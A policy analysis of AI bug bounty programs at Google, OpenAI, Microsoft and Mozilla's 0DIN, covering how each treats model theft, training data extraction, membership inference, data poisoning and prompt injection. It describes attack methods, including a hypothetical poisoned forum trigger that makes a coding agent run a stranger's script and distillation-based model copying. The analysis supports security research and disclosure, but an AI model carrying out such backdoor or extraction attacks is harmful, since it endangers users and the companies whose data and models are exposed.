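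Google put model theft attacks out of scope unless they extract the architecture and weights "precisely". This condition would have excluded most of the published work. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, for example, recovered at most a model's hidden dimension and its last layer, so a similar result on a Google model might well have earned no reward.

### A mislabeled attack

In its entry for training data extraction, Google adds that the attack is "also called membership inference". This is a mistake, since membership inference only tests whether the model trained on a record and doesn't recover it.

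The mistake matters to a researcher who can show, with good statistics, that an insurer's model was trained on a particular clinic's letter. Google's table listed his attack, membership inference, but he would fail the condition beside it because he hasn't reconstructed any training data. Google did accept other flaws that clearly met its general standards for a security or abuse issue, so his finding might still have qualified, but the table had no entry for proving membership alone.

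The requirement for a word-for-word copy also excludes a paraphrase, and Google's table has no entry for attribute inference that might cover one.

Google excluded the extraction of public text from its bounty and sent reports about copyrighted text to a separate channel. Ahmed and colleagues got Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce most of a Harry Potter book, a result that was outside the bounty for both reasons.

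Google handled all these flaws in a program for abuse, not its main program for security vulnerabilities. In a copy from March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain that a security vulnerability "requires a fix", while abuse risks are "often inherent to product features" and need protections that stop people from exploiting them at scale. The 2023 table still applied at that time, with awards from $100 to $13,337.

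Google's reward depended on the attack's impact and probability. A high-impact attack earned up to $13,337 if its probability was high, but only $1,337 if its probability was low. Google judged probability partly by what the attacker needs beforehand and how likely the victim is to notice. For poisoning, the first factor lowers the probability because an attacker has to get text past crawlers and filters, but the second raises it because a victim is unlikely to notice a backdoor that stays hidden until its trigger appears.

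### Google's reorganization in 2025

On October 6, 2025, Google moved AI flaws from its abuse program to a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a single set of rules and reward tables for security and abuse. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the program covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or other generative AI system is an integral part of the problem.

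The new classes mainly describe what an attack achieves rather than how it works. The descriptions in the table follow SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The three $5,000 figures come from *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

| Class | What the attack does | Highest base award |
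|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Persistently manipulates a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants persistent web code that other users see on a Google-branded site, with no warning that a user supplied it | $5,000 |

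Google also rewards reports of unauthorized access to server-side features and of persistent denial of service. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise a single award to $30,000.

Awards also depend on the product. The flagship tier covers the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier includes AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and less central Workspace applications, and a third tier covers most other AI features. A rogue action earns up to $15,000 in a standard product. Sensitive data exfiltration earns up to $15,000 in the flagship and standard tiers and up to $10,000 in the third.

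None of these classes names backdoors, poisoned training data or training data extraction. The absence of extraction is a little surprising, since a year earlier Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* had listed "training data exfiltration" among the new kinds of bug that generative AI had brought. But Google didn't announce that it was dropping anything. Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote that AI issues from the abuse program "have been moved" to the new one, and Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes the change as an improvement in clarity. Infosecurity Magazine also presents the classes as examples.

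Google probably folded the old entries into the new classes. In 2023, a backdoor qualified only if the output changed a victim's account or data, which is how Google now describes a rogue action. A researcher who found such a backdoor would lose nothing because the old entry is gone, and the highest base award is larger than before.

Training data extraction fits this class less clearly. A memorized letter from a clinic is sensitive, and the patient never approved its release. But "without user approval" seems to describe an assistant that leaks its own user's files, and the patient may never have used the product. Google could reasonably accept or reject such a report under it.

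Google still uses the name "model theft" for copying a model's parameters, but the maximum award seems to have fallen. Under the abuse program, a high-impact, high-probability theft could have earned up to $13,337. The base award is now up to $5,000, which is less than Google pays for a leak of one user's sensitive data.

SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both report that Google's program excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Google presumably still accepts attacks that use a prompt injection, but only if the researcher shows the harm that follows, since an injected instruction is an obvious way to cause a rogue action.

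### OpenAI's two programs

OpenAI has two public bounties, one for security and one for safety. When it opened the security bounty in April 2023, it excluded reports about the content of prompts and responses unless they had an "additional directly verifiable security impact", as TechTarget reported. OpenAI argued that model safety problems don't suit a bounty because they are not discrete bugs.

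In a July 2024 copy of its security bounty rules, OpenAI directs model problems to a feedback form and pays nothing for them. The one exception is that, in "some very limited cases", it may reward academic research on the disclosure of model weights or training data, which researchers submit as a paper by email. This could cover inferential disclosure like the 2023 extraction from ChatGPT, but the rules state no payment amount or standard of proof.

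OpenAI (2026) launched the newer safety bounty on March 25 for abuse and safety risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reports that it runs on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bounties for many companies, under the security bounty's rules with some additions. According to Briefly's news summary, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, awards go up to $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity problems with clear recommendations for fixing them.

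OpenAI's announcement includes vulnerabilities that expose proprietary information, and specifically model output that returns proprietary information "related to reasoning". Someone who recovered a model's hidden reasoning would therefore have a clear claim. Weights and unpublished details of the architecture are also proprietary, so a vulnerability that exposes them should qualify under the general wording. The announcement doesn't mention poisoning, training data extraction or system prompts, though a system prompt might qualify if OpenAI regards it as proprietary.

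Training data is harder to classify. A private letter in the data belongs to the person who wrote it, so "OpenAI proprietary information" is an odd description. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Leaking a patient's diagnosis is plainly harmful, but removing memorized text from a model's weights isn't a discrete step, so the researcher would do better to recommend an output filter.

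### Mozilla's 0DIN

Mozilla's 0DIN pays for reports of flaws in other companies' models, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. It turns the reports into commercial products such as security scanners, so a flaw can be useful to 0DIN even if it can't fix it. It also tries to notify the affected company.

0DIN explicitly includes training-time attacks. Its *Security Boundaries*, in a copy from May 2026, has a content manipulation category that covers "poisoning the training data" to introduce backdoors, biases and triggers. In its example, someone hides malicious instructions in public training text. After retraining, a secret phrase makes the model output code that attacks users when a web page displays it.

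0DIN's terms, last updated on October 2, 2026, rate content manipulation as at least High severity, a level that pays up to $5,000. Unlike Google in 2023, 0DIN doesn't require a change to a victim's account. Its category also mentions biases, so it could cover poisoning that only tilts a model's recommendations. But the category is broad enough to include misleading data that a model reads after training, which Microsoft would call prompt injection, so the High rating doesn't necessarily reflect a judgment about poisoning.

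0DIN offers its highest amount, $15,000, for model theft, which it calls "weights and layers disclosure". Its October terms cover extracting a closed model's intellectual property "such that it can be replicated", while a June 2026 copy of its *Program Scope* refers to "extracting or deducing" learned parameters and details of the architecture. A copy trained on a model's answers might meet only the first description.

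The example for this flaw also conflicts with the terms. In the example, a researcher gets the weights by attacking the servers that run the model. Under the terms, model bugs must exist in the model itself, not in the software around it. An attack on the servers would be ordinary information disclosure under Microsoft's classification.

0DIN is even less consistent about system prompts. Its October terms rate system prompt extraction Low. Its June price list lists $100 for it but marks it "N/A" for every model in scope, so 0DIN apparently doesn't pay the $100. *AI Bug Bounty*, a 0DIN overview copied on December 4, 2026, puts extraction in the Medium tier, which pays up to $2,500. That figure is less reliable because the terms and the price list are more specific than the overview.

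The same overview puts "exfiltration of training data" in the High tier, at up to $5,000, but doesn't specify whether the data has to be private. Reproducing famous books seems to fall under copyright violation instead. *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026) lists verbatim book reproduction as an example of that category, which is one of the content categories 0DIN uses to test jailbreaks. Since March 2026, a jailbreak has had to work in at least two of these categories, so a technique that recovered only novels would no longer qualify.

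0DIN encourages researchers to send a short summary of a flaw first. It promises to say within three business days whether the flaw is in scope and roughly how much 0DIN would pay for it, which is useful when the published definitions disagree.

### What 264 vendors' policies cover

Google, Microsoft and 0DIN are unusual in having detailed rules for these flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined how 264 companies that make AI products handle vulnerability reports. They took the companies from lists of products in nine AI-related categories, published by the market research firm Gartner. They searched for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and in security.txt, a standard file where websites publish security contacts.

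The researchers found 168 policies or contact notices, and 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI flaws. They sorted the relevant text into 422 passages and labeled each by topic. Two researchers independently labeled a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.816). The team also used archived copies to trace 205 changes to AI-related rules between 2018 and August 2025.

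Piao and colleagues divided the vendors into three groups:

- **Proactive** vendors (46, or 17%) say how to report AI flaws, though some of them offer only an unpaid channel.
- **Silent** vendors (115, or 44%) accept reports but have no published rules for AI flaws.
- **Restrictive** vendors (103, or 39%) either reject AI reports or have no reporting channel at all.

"Restrictive" is a misleading name for the last group, because 96 of its 103 members had no channel for reporting any flaw and only seven explicitly refused AI reports. A policy that doesn't mention AI doesn't necessarily rule out such reports either. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has a policy like this but had fixed a prompt injection flaw.

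Policies that did mention poisoning or inference usually accepted them. The study counted the following statements about scope:

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Inference attacks | 4 | 1 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

Piao and colleagues report these results as acceptance rates, such as 90% for model extraction. The rates are accurate but easy to misread, because they exclude vendors that didn't mention the flaw. There were six statements accepting data poisoning among 264 vendors, so explicit coverage was rare. It may since have become rarer, because Microsoft removed model manipulation from its award tables and Google replaced its 2023 categories just after the study's data end in August 2025.

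The vendors were also slow to cover model theft. The first academic attack dates from 2016, but according to Piao and colleagues, no vendor confirmed that such attacks were in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection.

Anthropic and Meta are among the nine vendors that the study calls active supporters. Anthropic said it sought reports on "model safety concerns" in its Claude models, and it had expanded its bounty to cover weaknesses in its safeguards. This suggests an emphasis on jailbreaks rather than poisoning or inference.

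Meta, like Amazon and Microsoft, gave considerable attention to model theft in its policy. It excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". A strict reading could rule out an extraction attack that succeeds once in twenty attempts, even if the recovered text is clearly private. Meta also reduced awards in some cases, including when the exposed assets were "intentionally scrapable".

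These descriptions should be read with some caution. Piao and colleagues attribute to Microsoft a definition that matches Google's 2023 table almost word for word, so their attributions aren't entirely reliable. They also list OpenAI among the vendors with only an unpaid channel for AI flaws, which stopped being true when OpenAI opened its safety bounty in March 2026.

### The programs side by side

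The next table compares programs whose positions on particular flaws are known from published rules or detailed reports. "Not named" means the flaw has no category of its own, although a report might qualify by its effect. Anthropic and Meta have no rows because Piao and colleagues describe the two companies' policies without saying how each treats all four flaws.

| Program and date | Manipulation during training | Training data extraction | Model theft | System prompt leak |
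|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2023 to October 2025 | Paid if a victim's account or data changes | Paid if the data is sensitive and non-public | Paid if the copy is exact | Paid if the prompt contains sensitive information |
| Google, from October 2025 | Not named | Not named | Paid, up to $5,000 | Not named |
| OpenAI security bounty, July 2024 | Unpaid as a model issue | Unpaid, apart from rare awards for research | Unpaid if it is a model issue, apart from rare awards for research | Unpaid as a model issue |
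| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Not named | Not named | Covered if it exposes proprietary information | Not named |
| 0DIN, May to December 2026 | Paid, up to $5,000 | Paid, up to $5,000 | Paid, up to $15,000 | Listed, but marked "N/A" for every model in June |
| Microsoft's consumer Copilot, 2026 | No category | Paid, up to $4,000 | Paid, up to $8,000 | Excluded |

Model theft has the widest support, perhaps because the company running the bounty is also the victim. Piao and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the acceptance of model extraction in their sample. But the programs mean different things by theft, so the agreement is partly superficial.

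### A report of a functional copy

Suppose a researcher sends a company's model many questions, trains his own model on the answers, and shows that the copy does nearly as well as the original on a wide range of tests. He never obtains any of the original weights.

Microsoft's definition is the most favorable to him because it includes a "functionally equivalent copy", though he would still have to persuade Microsoft that a copy that works "nearly as well" is equivalent. Google's 2023 table excluded him because he hasn't precisely extracted the architecture or weights. Google's 2025 program would probably reject him too, because the current class covers extracting a model's parameters, and his copy has its own.

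OpenAI's bounties have no obvious category for a researcher who copies a model by training another on its answers. OpenAI sells those answers, so it is hard to argue that any of them exposed proprietary information. He might have a better case if he describes how he collected them. The safety bounty covers ways to bypass anti-automation controls and evade account bans, both of which matter to anyone copying a model on a large scale. He would then be reporting a flaw in account defenses, and whether he trained a model afterwards would hardly matter.

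0DIN might or might not decide that his work qualifies. He has replicated a closed model, which meets the October terms, but he hasn't deduced its learned parameters, as the June description requires. Since up to $15,000 depends on the decision, he should send 0DIN a summary before he spends money on the full experiment.

### A report of poisoning

Suppose a researcher finds that a popular coding agent downloads and runs a script from a stranger's server whenever a request contains a certain file path. He sees the same path and command in old forum posts, and suspects someone posted them to poison the agent's training data.

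In this version of the case, the agent belongs to Google and the script can change the victim's files. Google's 2023 entry for backdoors fits this well. The researcher would have to show that the path triggers the behavior reliably, a stricter standard than Hu and colleagues used in their experiments, where one success in 32 attempts was enough. Under the 2025 rules, the flaw would presumably be a rogue action. If the agent were Jules, the highest base award would be $15,000.

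OpenAI's safety bounty could also cover the flaw if the agent were OpenAI's. Poisoning isn't on the program's list, but the program accepts reports that an OpenAI agent performs a potentially harmful action if the harm is plausible and material. The researcher could recommend that the agent ask for permission before it runs a downloaded script. This wouldn't remove the backdoor, but it is practical and doesn't require retraining.

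He therefore doesn't have to prove to Google or OpenAI that the forum posts caused the behavior, as Microsoft's former category would have required.

0DIN would probably treat the report as content manipulation, worth up to $5,000. Its category for agents pays up to $15,000 for unauthorized code execution, but the attack must start with a prompt injection. A file path that the victim types during ordinary work is not a prompt injection. If the trigger were a strange string that the attacker had put on a web page, the researcher could argue that it was an injection, even though the string contains no instruction.

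The result changes if the poisoned agent only recommends one company's software over another's. Google's 2023 table excluded this because it doesn't change an account or data, and Google's 2025 rules don't count it as a rogue action. OpenAI would want to see material harm. Only 0DIN's definition mentions biases, so 0DIN is the most promising place to send the report.

A researcher who planted the forum posts to test the attack would be ineligible at 0DIN, which excludes anyone who contributed to the vulnerability. The researcher would probably also have broken Google's March 2025 rules, which prohibited tests that compromise data belonging to others.

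## Can outside researchers demonstrate these flaws, and what have programs paid for?

Convincing proof of a flaw in either category usually requires obtaining protected data, sending a great many requests or changing something that other people use, and bounty programs restrict all three. The problem is worse for poisoning attacks. A researcher who plants forum posts to test one would have some of the best evidence an outsider can get, but could lose the award for how he got it.

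### Microsoft's rules of engagement

Microsoft applies the same testing rules to all its online services, including AI. In a July 2026 copy, it bars researchers from accessing data or systems they don't own without explicit permission, running denial-of-service tests, or doing "automated testing that generates excessive traffic". Microsoft doesn't say how many requests count as excessive.

Read literally, Microsoft's ban on access forbids researchers to make findings that Microsoft pays for. The company's examples of forbidden access begin with "extracting training data, model architectures, model weights", yet in late November 2026 it still offered up to $8,000 for inferential information disclosure in Copilot.

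The two can probably be reconciled, since Microsoft allows an "initial proof of concept" and prohibits only what goes beyond it. Researchers who come across someone else's data by accident must stop, tell Microsoft and delete the data. Leaking one passage would therefore probably be acceptable, but leaking a thousand would not. Microsoft also says that a product's own bounty terms override its general terms where they conflict, which helps researchers a little because Copilot's terms list the award. But those terms also require them to follow the rules of engagement, so they should ask Microsoft first. Microsoft treats such contact as "a significant factor" in deciding whether someone broke the rules in good faith.

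Microsoft encourages researchers to create test accounts and look for leaks between them. It also encourages attempts to get around the restrictions in a system prompt, but leaking the prompt itself earns no bounty.

### What each flaw takes to prove

The table compares the evidence that would settle each kind of report with what an outsider can do under Microsoft's rules.

| Flaw | Conclusive evidence | Main obstacle | Within the rules |
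|---|---|---|---|
| Input extraction | A secret typed into one account comes out of another | Hardly any | The full test, with two accounts of his own |
| Training data reconstruction | An exact copy of a private record, matched to the training data | Ban on extracting training data, and no access to the data | Reporting the first passage |
| Membership inference | Correct results on many known members and non-members | No list of members, and heavy traffic | Tests on texts he wrote himself |
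| Property inference | A correct estimate for the whole dataset | Only the company knows the true figure | Very little |
| Model theft | Weights or a working copy, compared with the original | Ban on extracting weights, and heavy traffic | A small test, with permission |
| Poisoning | Bad behavior in the poisoned model but not in a control | Possible harm to users, and no control model | Showing that he could have changed the data |

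Input extraction is the easiest to demonstrate. The researcher types a random string of 20 letters into one account and tries to extract it from another. The model has about a 1 in 2 × 10²⁸ chance of producing the string by luck, so one success is enough. The researcher can check the output because they created the string, and the test exposes no one else's data unless the flaw returns a stranger's text instead. Gu and colleagues used much the same design, with a "victim" and an "attacker" account, to audit prompt caches.

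Reconstruction is harder to demonstrate because an outside researcher can't check a private letter against the web. Extracting more passages would strengthen the evidence that the model is copying rather than inventing, but each one takes the researcher further past the initial proof of concept. The researchers who extracted over 10,000 passages from ChatGPT in 2023 went far beyond what Microsoft would now call minimal. In the Copilot program, a researcher can at least submit the conversation ID and delete their own copy. Microsoft's engineers could then search the training data for the passage, but the researcher has to trust them to do so and not dismiss it as a hallucination.

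Anthropic similarly expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Retrieving one row of a database might be enough to prove an SQL injection, but the minimum for a statistical flaw depends on how certain the company wants to be.

That minimum can be very large for membership inference. If an attack has a 10% true-positive rate, its false-positive rate must be about 0.005% for a positive result to raise the probability of membership from 1% to 95%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a researcher would have to test about 60,000 known non-members (texts that weren't in the training data) without a single false positive. The researcher could write these texts, but they would have to resemble the real training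 texts closely, or the attack might only be detecting the difference in style. Known members are harder to find, because a customer of the insurer knows what letters he sent but not whether the insurer trained on them.

For model theft, Google's 2023 rules required the exact architecture or weights, while Microsoft's rules bar researchers from extracting either. The researchers who recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models had OpenAI's permission, and getting permission is the safest course under any of these rules.

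### Poisoning a live model

Poisoning is the flaw that outside researchers can least safely test in full. A successful test puts a backdoor into a model that other people use, and the researcher can't remove it. Microsoft prohibits researchers from damaging data without the owner's written consent and from harming its services for other users.

The result may also take months to appear. The developer has to collect the poisoned text, keep it through filtering, train a model on it and release the model. If nothing happens, the researcher can't tell whether the text never reached training or was used and had no effect. The bounty may change while the researcher waits. Someone who planted text in spring 2025 to test Copilot would have found by late September that Microsoft no longer listed an award for model manipulation.

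Researchers have therefore mostly poisoned models they trained themselves, or stopped before serving any poisoned data. Carlini and colleagues, for example, bought expired domains but served only errors from them. They showed that an attacker could use the domains to deliver poisoned data, without putting anything into anyone's model themselves.

A researcher could go slightly further by publishing a harmless invented sentence on his own website and checking whether later models can complete it. If the sentence were unusual enough, a correct completion would be good evidence that text from his site had reached the training data. It wouldn't show that a backdoor could enter the same way and survive post-training. Copilot's award table also has no obvious row for the finding.

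### Reports and payments

Google has published the most about its AI bounty. In its first year, which ended in October 2024, Google received over 140 reports about generative AI and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, which Google says is similar to the rate for its bounty programs overall. If Google paid only for the reports that led to changes, the average reward was a little over $2,000.

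Payments then rose quickly, and by October 2025 the total for AI issues had passed $430,000, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn. Much of the increase probably came from an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April, where Google received over 70 reports and paid more than $400,000. For the whole of 2025, Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws, about 5% of the $17.1 million it paid for flaws of every kind, according to heise online's *Google*. The Tokyo event would account for roughly 45% of the AI payments.

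The published figures differ. Heise online attributes $390,000 of the $890,000 to the dedicated AI program that Google opened in October, while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the whole $890,000 to that program, which would mean that none of it came from the Tokyo awards.

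Microsoft publishes totals for its bounty programs as a whole, so its figures reveal less about AI.

| Period or event | Reports | Researchers | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2025 | Total not given | 344 | $17 million |
| Zero Day Quest, 2025 (Copilot and cloud services) | Over 600 submitted | Not given | Over $1.6 million |
| Year to June 2026 | 2,531 eligible | 562 | Over $20 million |

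The first two rows come from Microsoft (2025) and the third from eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). In the latest year, the average eligible report earned about $7,900. Microsoft did not split the Zero Day Quest awards between Copilot and cloud services, so even those figures don't show how much it paid for AI flaws.

None of these accounts breaks the payments down by type of AI flaw or reports an award for model poisoning or an inference attack. The AI finding that heise online describes, a logic error in Gemini that let someone bypass a phone's lock screen, is closer to a conventional flaw. Microsoft or Google may have paid for reports of poisoning or inference attacks without announcing it, but there is no public record of Microsoft paying for model manipulation in the two years it offered to.

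### Do bounties suit these flaws?

The first argument against using bounties for these flaws is that they can be hard to reproduce. Google's staff found that even a well-written report with a clear video sometimes wasn't enough to reproduce a flaw. When an attempt fails, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw "just happens about once every hundred times".

Microsoft requires researchers to keep a report confidential until it has fixed the flaw, and a flaw in a model's weights may have to wait for the next model. Until the fix, researchers can't submit the finding to a conference or for paper review, and they forfeit the bounty if they set a deadline for the repair. These terms suit web flaws that engineers can fix in weeks, but they conflict with how academics have handled most of the work on extraction. The researchers who studied ChatGPT in 2023,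 for example, gave OpenAI 90 days and then published. They would have lost any award if they had reported a flaw to Microsoft with the same deadline.

Google is more flexible about publication. It asks for reasonable notice beforehand but says "we buy bugs, not silence", and it comments on draft disclosures that researchers choose to share.

Bounty programs also assume that one company is responsible for each flaw. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. But someone who gets Copilot to reproduce a private letter can't tell from the output whether the letter came from OpenAI's pretraining data or from something Microsoft added, so they don't know which company to report it to.

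Paying the first person to report a flaw is also difficult. If two researchers extract different letters from the same model, the second may have found a new leak or just another example of the old one. Google gave this as one reason for excluding jailbreaks, and another was that any model may have an infinite number of them. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a reward program isn't "the right format" for harmful and false content. Google kept the theft of model parameters and leaks of sensitive data in its program.

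These objections apply to some flaws more than others. Input extraction is easy to prove, and a provider can usually repair it without retraining, by separating caches or fixing how it loads conversations, so a bounty suits it about as well as it suits a web flaw. Bounties suit membership inference and poisoning much less well. Google's finding that AI reports led to changes about as often as other reports is mildly encouraging, but it is probably weak evidence about either of these, because it covers all reports about generative AI.

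Supporters of published categories can reply that, besides any award, a category gives researchers somewhere to send a finding, and the program's terms can protect them from legal action. Microsoft promises not to sue or report anyone for accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It treats research that follows the policy as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It also waives claims under US copyright law against researchers who bypass its technical protections, and waives restrictions in its other site policies as far as the research requires.

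This is a good reason to publish categories even for flaws that are hard to reward. Microsoft asks researchers to contact it before doing anything its policy doesn't address, which has arguably included poisoning since September 2025. It could restore the protection without the award by describing which poisoning experiments it accepts. It already takes reports of harmful content without paying for them.

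### Safe harbors for AI research

A safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against people who do research in good faith under agreed rules. US security researchers gained some protection in 2022, when the Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

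Losing an account is a particular worry because most AI research needs continued access to the model. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. A talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, adds that some researchers fear hurting their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

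Companies' existing promises varied widely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether someone had acted in good faith, and that such protections covered only traditional security issues, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, allowed adversarial attacks on its interface but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. That wording seems broad enough to include attacks that infer training data, though the Institute found its scope somewhat ambiguous.

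Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major foundation model developer yet offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. It urged policymakers to make a safe harbor a top priority.

HackerOne published a standard version for its customers on January 20, 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action against it, and to make limited exceptions to restrictive terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorized research. The framework is voluntary and covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls (HackerOne, 2026).

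This limit matters for both categories because many products run on another company's model. If the insurer adopted the framework, a researcher could safely test whether its chat software mixed up customers' conversations. Trying to extract memorized text from the supplier's model through the same chat window would be less safe, because the insurer can't give permission on the supplier's behalf. Microsoft's promise has the same gap. Before it shares the contents of a report with an affected third party, it gets that party's written commitment not to take legal action over the report. But Microsoft can't bind a third party that learns of the testing some other way.

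### Invited testing and test copies

Companies avoid some of these problems by inviting particular researchers to events, as Google did in Tokyo and Microsoft did with Zero Day Quest. Engineers and researchers can try to reproduce a flaw together there, which should help with attacks that work only occasionally. Google has also planned grants for selected researchers to study some kinds of flaw outside its bounty's scope, including jailbreaks. A grant can pay for months of careful measurement even if the result is negative.

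OpenAI has a standing network of outside testers. According to CyberScoop, it selects them from applicants, commissions the work itself, and may use a member for as little as five to ten hours a year. That is too little time for most studies of poisoning or membership inference. The company also chooses both the testers and the questions, and according to the talk on safe harbors, relying on selective programs leaves many researchers unrepresented.

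A test copy of the model would help researchers demonstrate the statistical flaws more than an invitation alone. The insurer could write 1,000 invented letters, fine-tune a copy of its model on half of them and let researchers try to identify that half. It would know which letters were used, no real patient could be harmed, and heavy traffic to the copy wouldn't disturb customers. To measure very low false-positive rates, it could generate tens of thousands more letters in the same style and leave them out of training. To test for poisoning, a researcher could submit documents, and the company could train one small model with them and another without them.

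Such tests would be expensive, and a small model may respond to the same poisoning differently than the real product would. Microsoft's bounty terms and rules of engagement don't offer researchers copies of this kind.

A researcher can also report a flaw without seeking a bounty. Microsoft lets people opt out of its bounty program by email, so an academic who needs to publish by a certain date can give up the money and still warn the company. Microsoft wrote its safe harbor for research under its bounty terms, so the academic may want to check first whether it would still apply. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.
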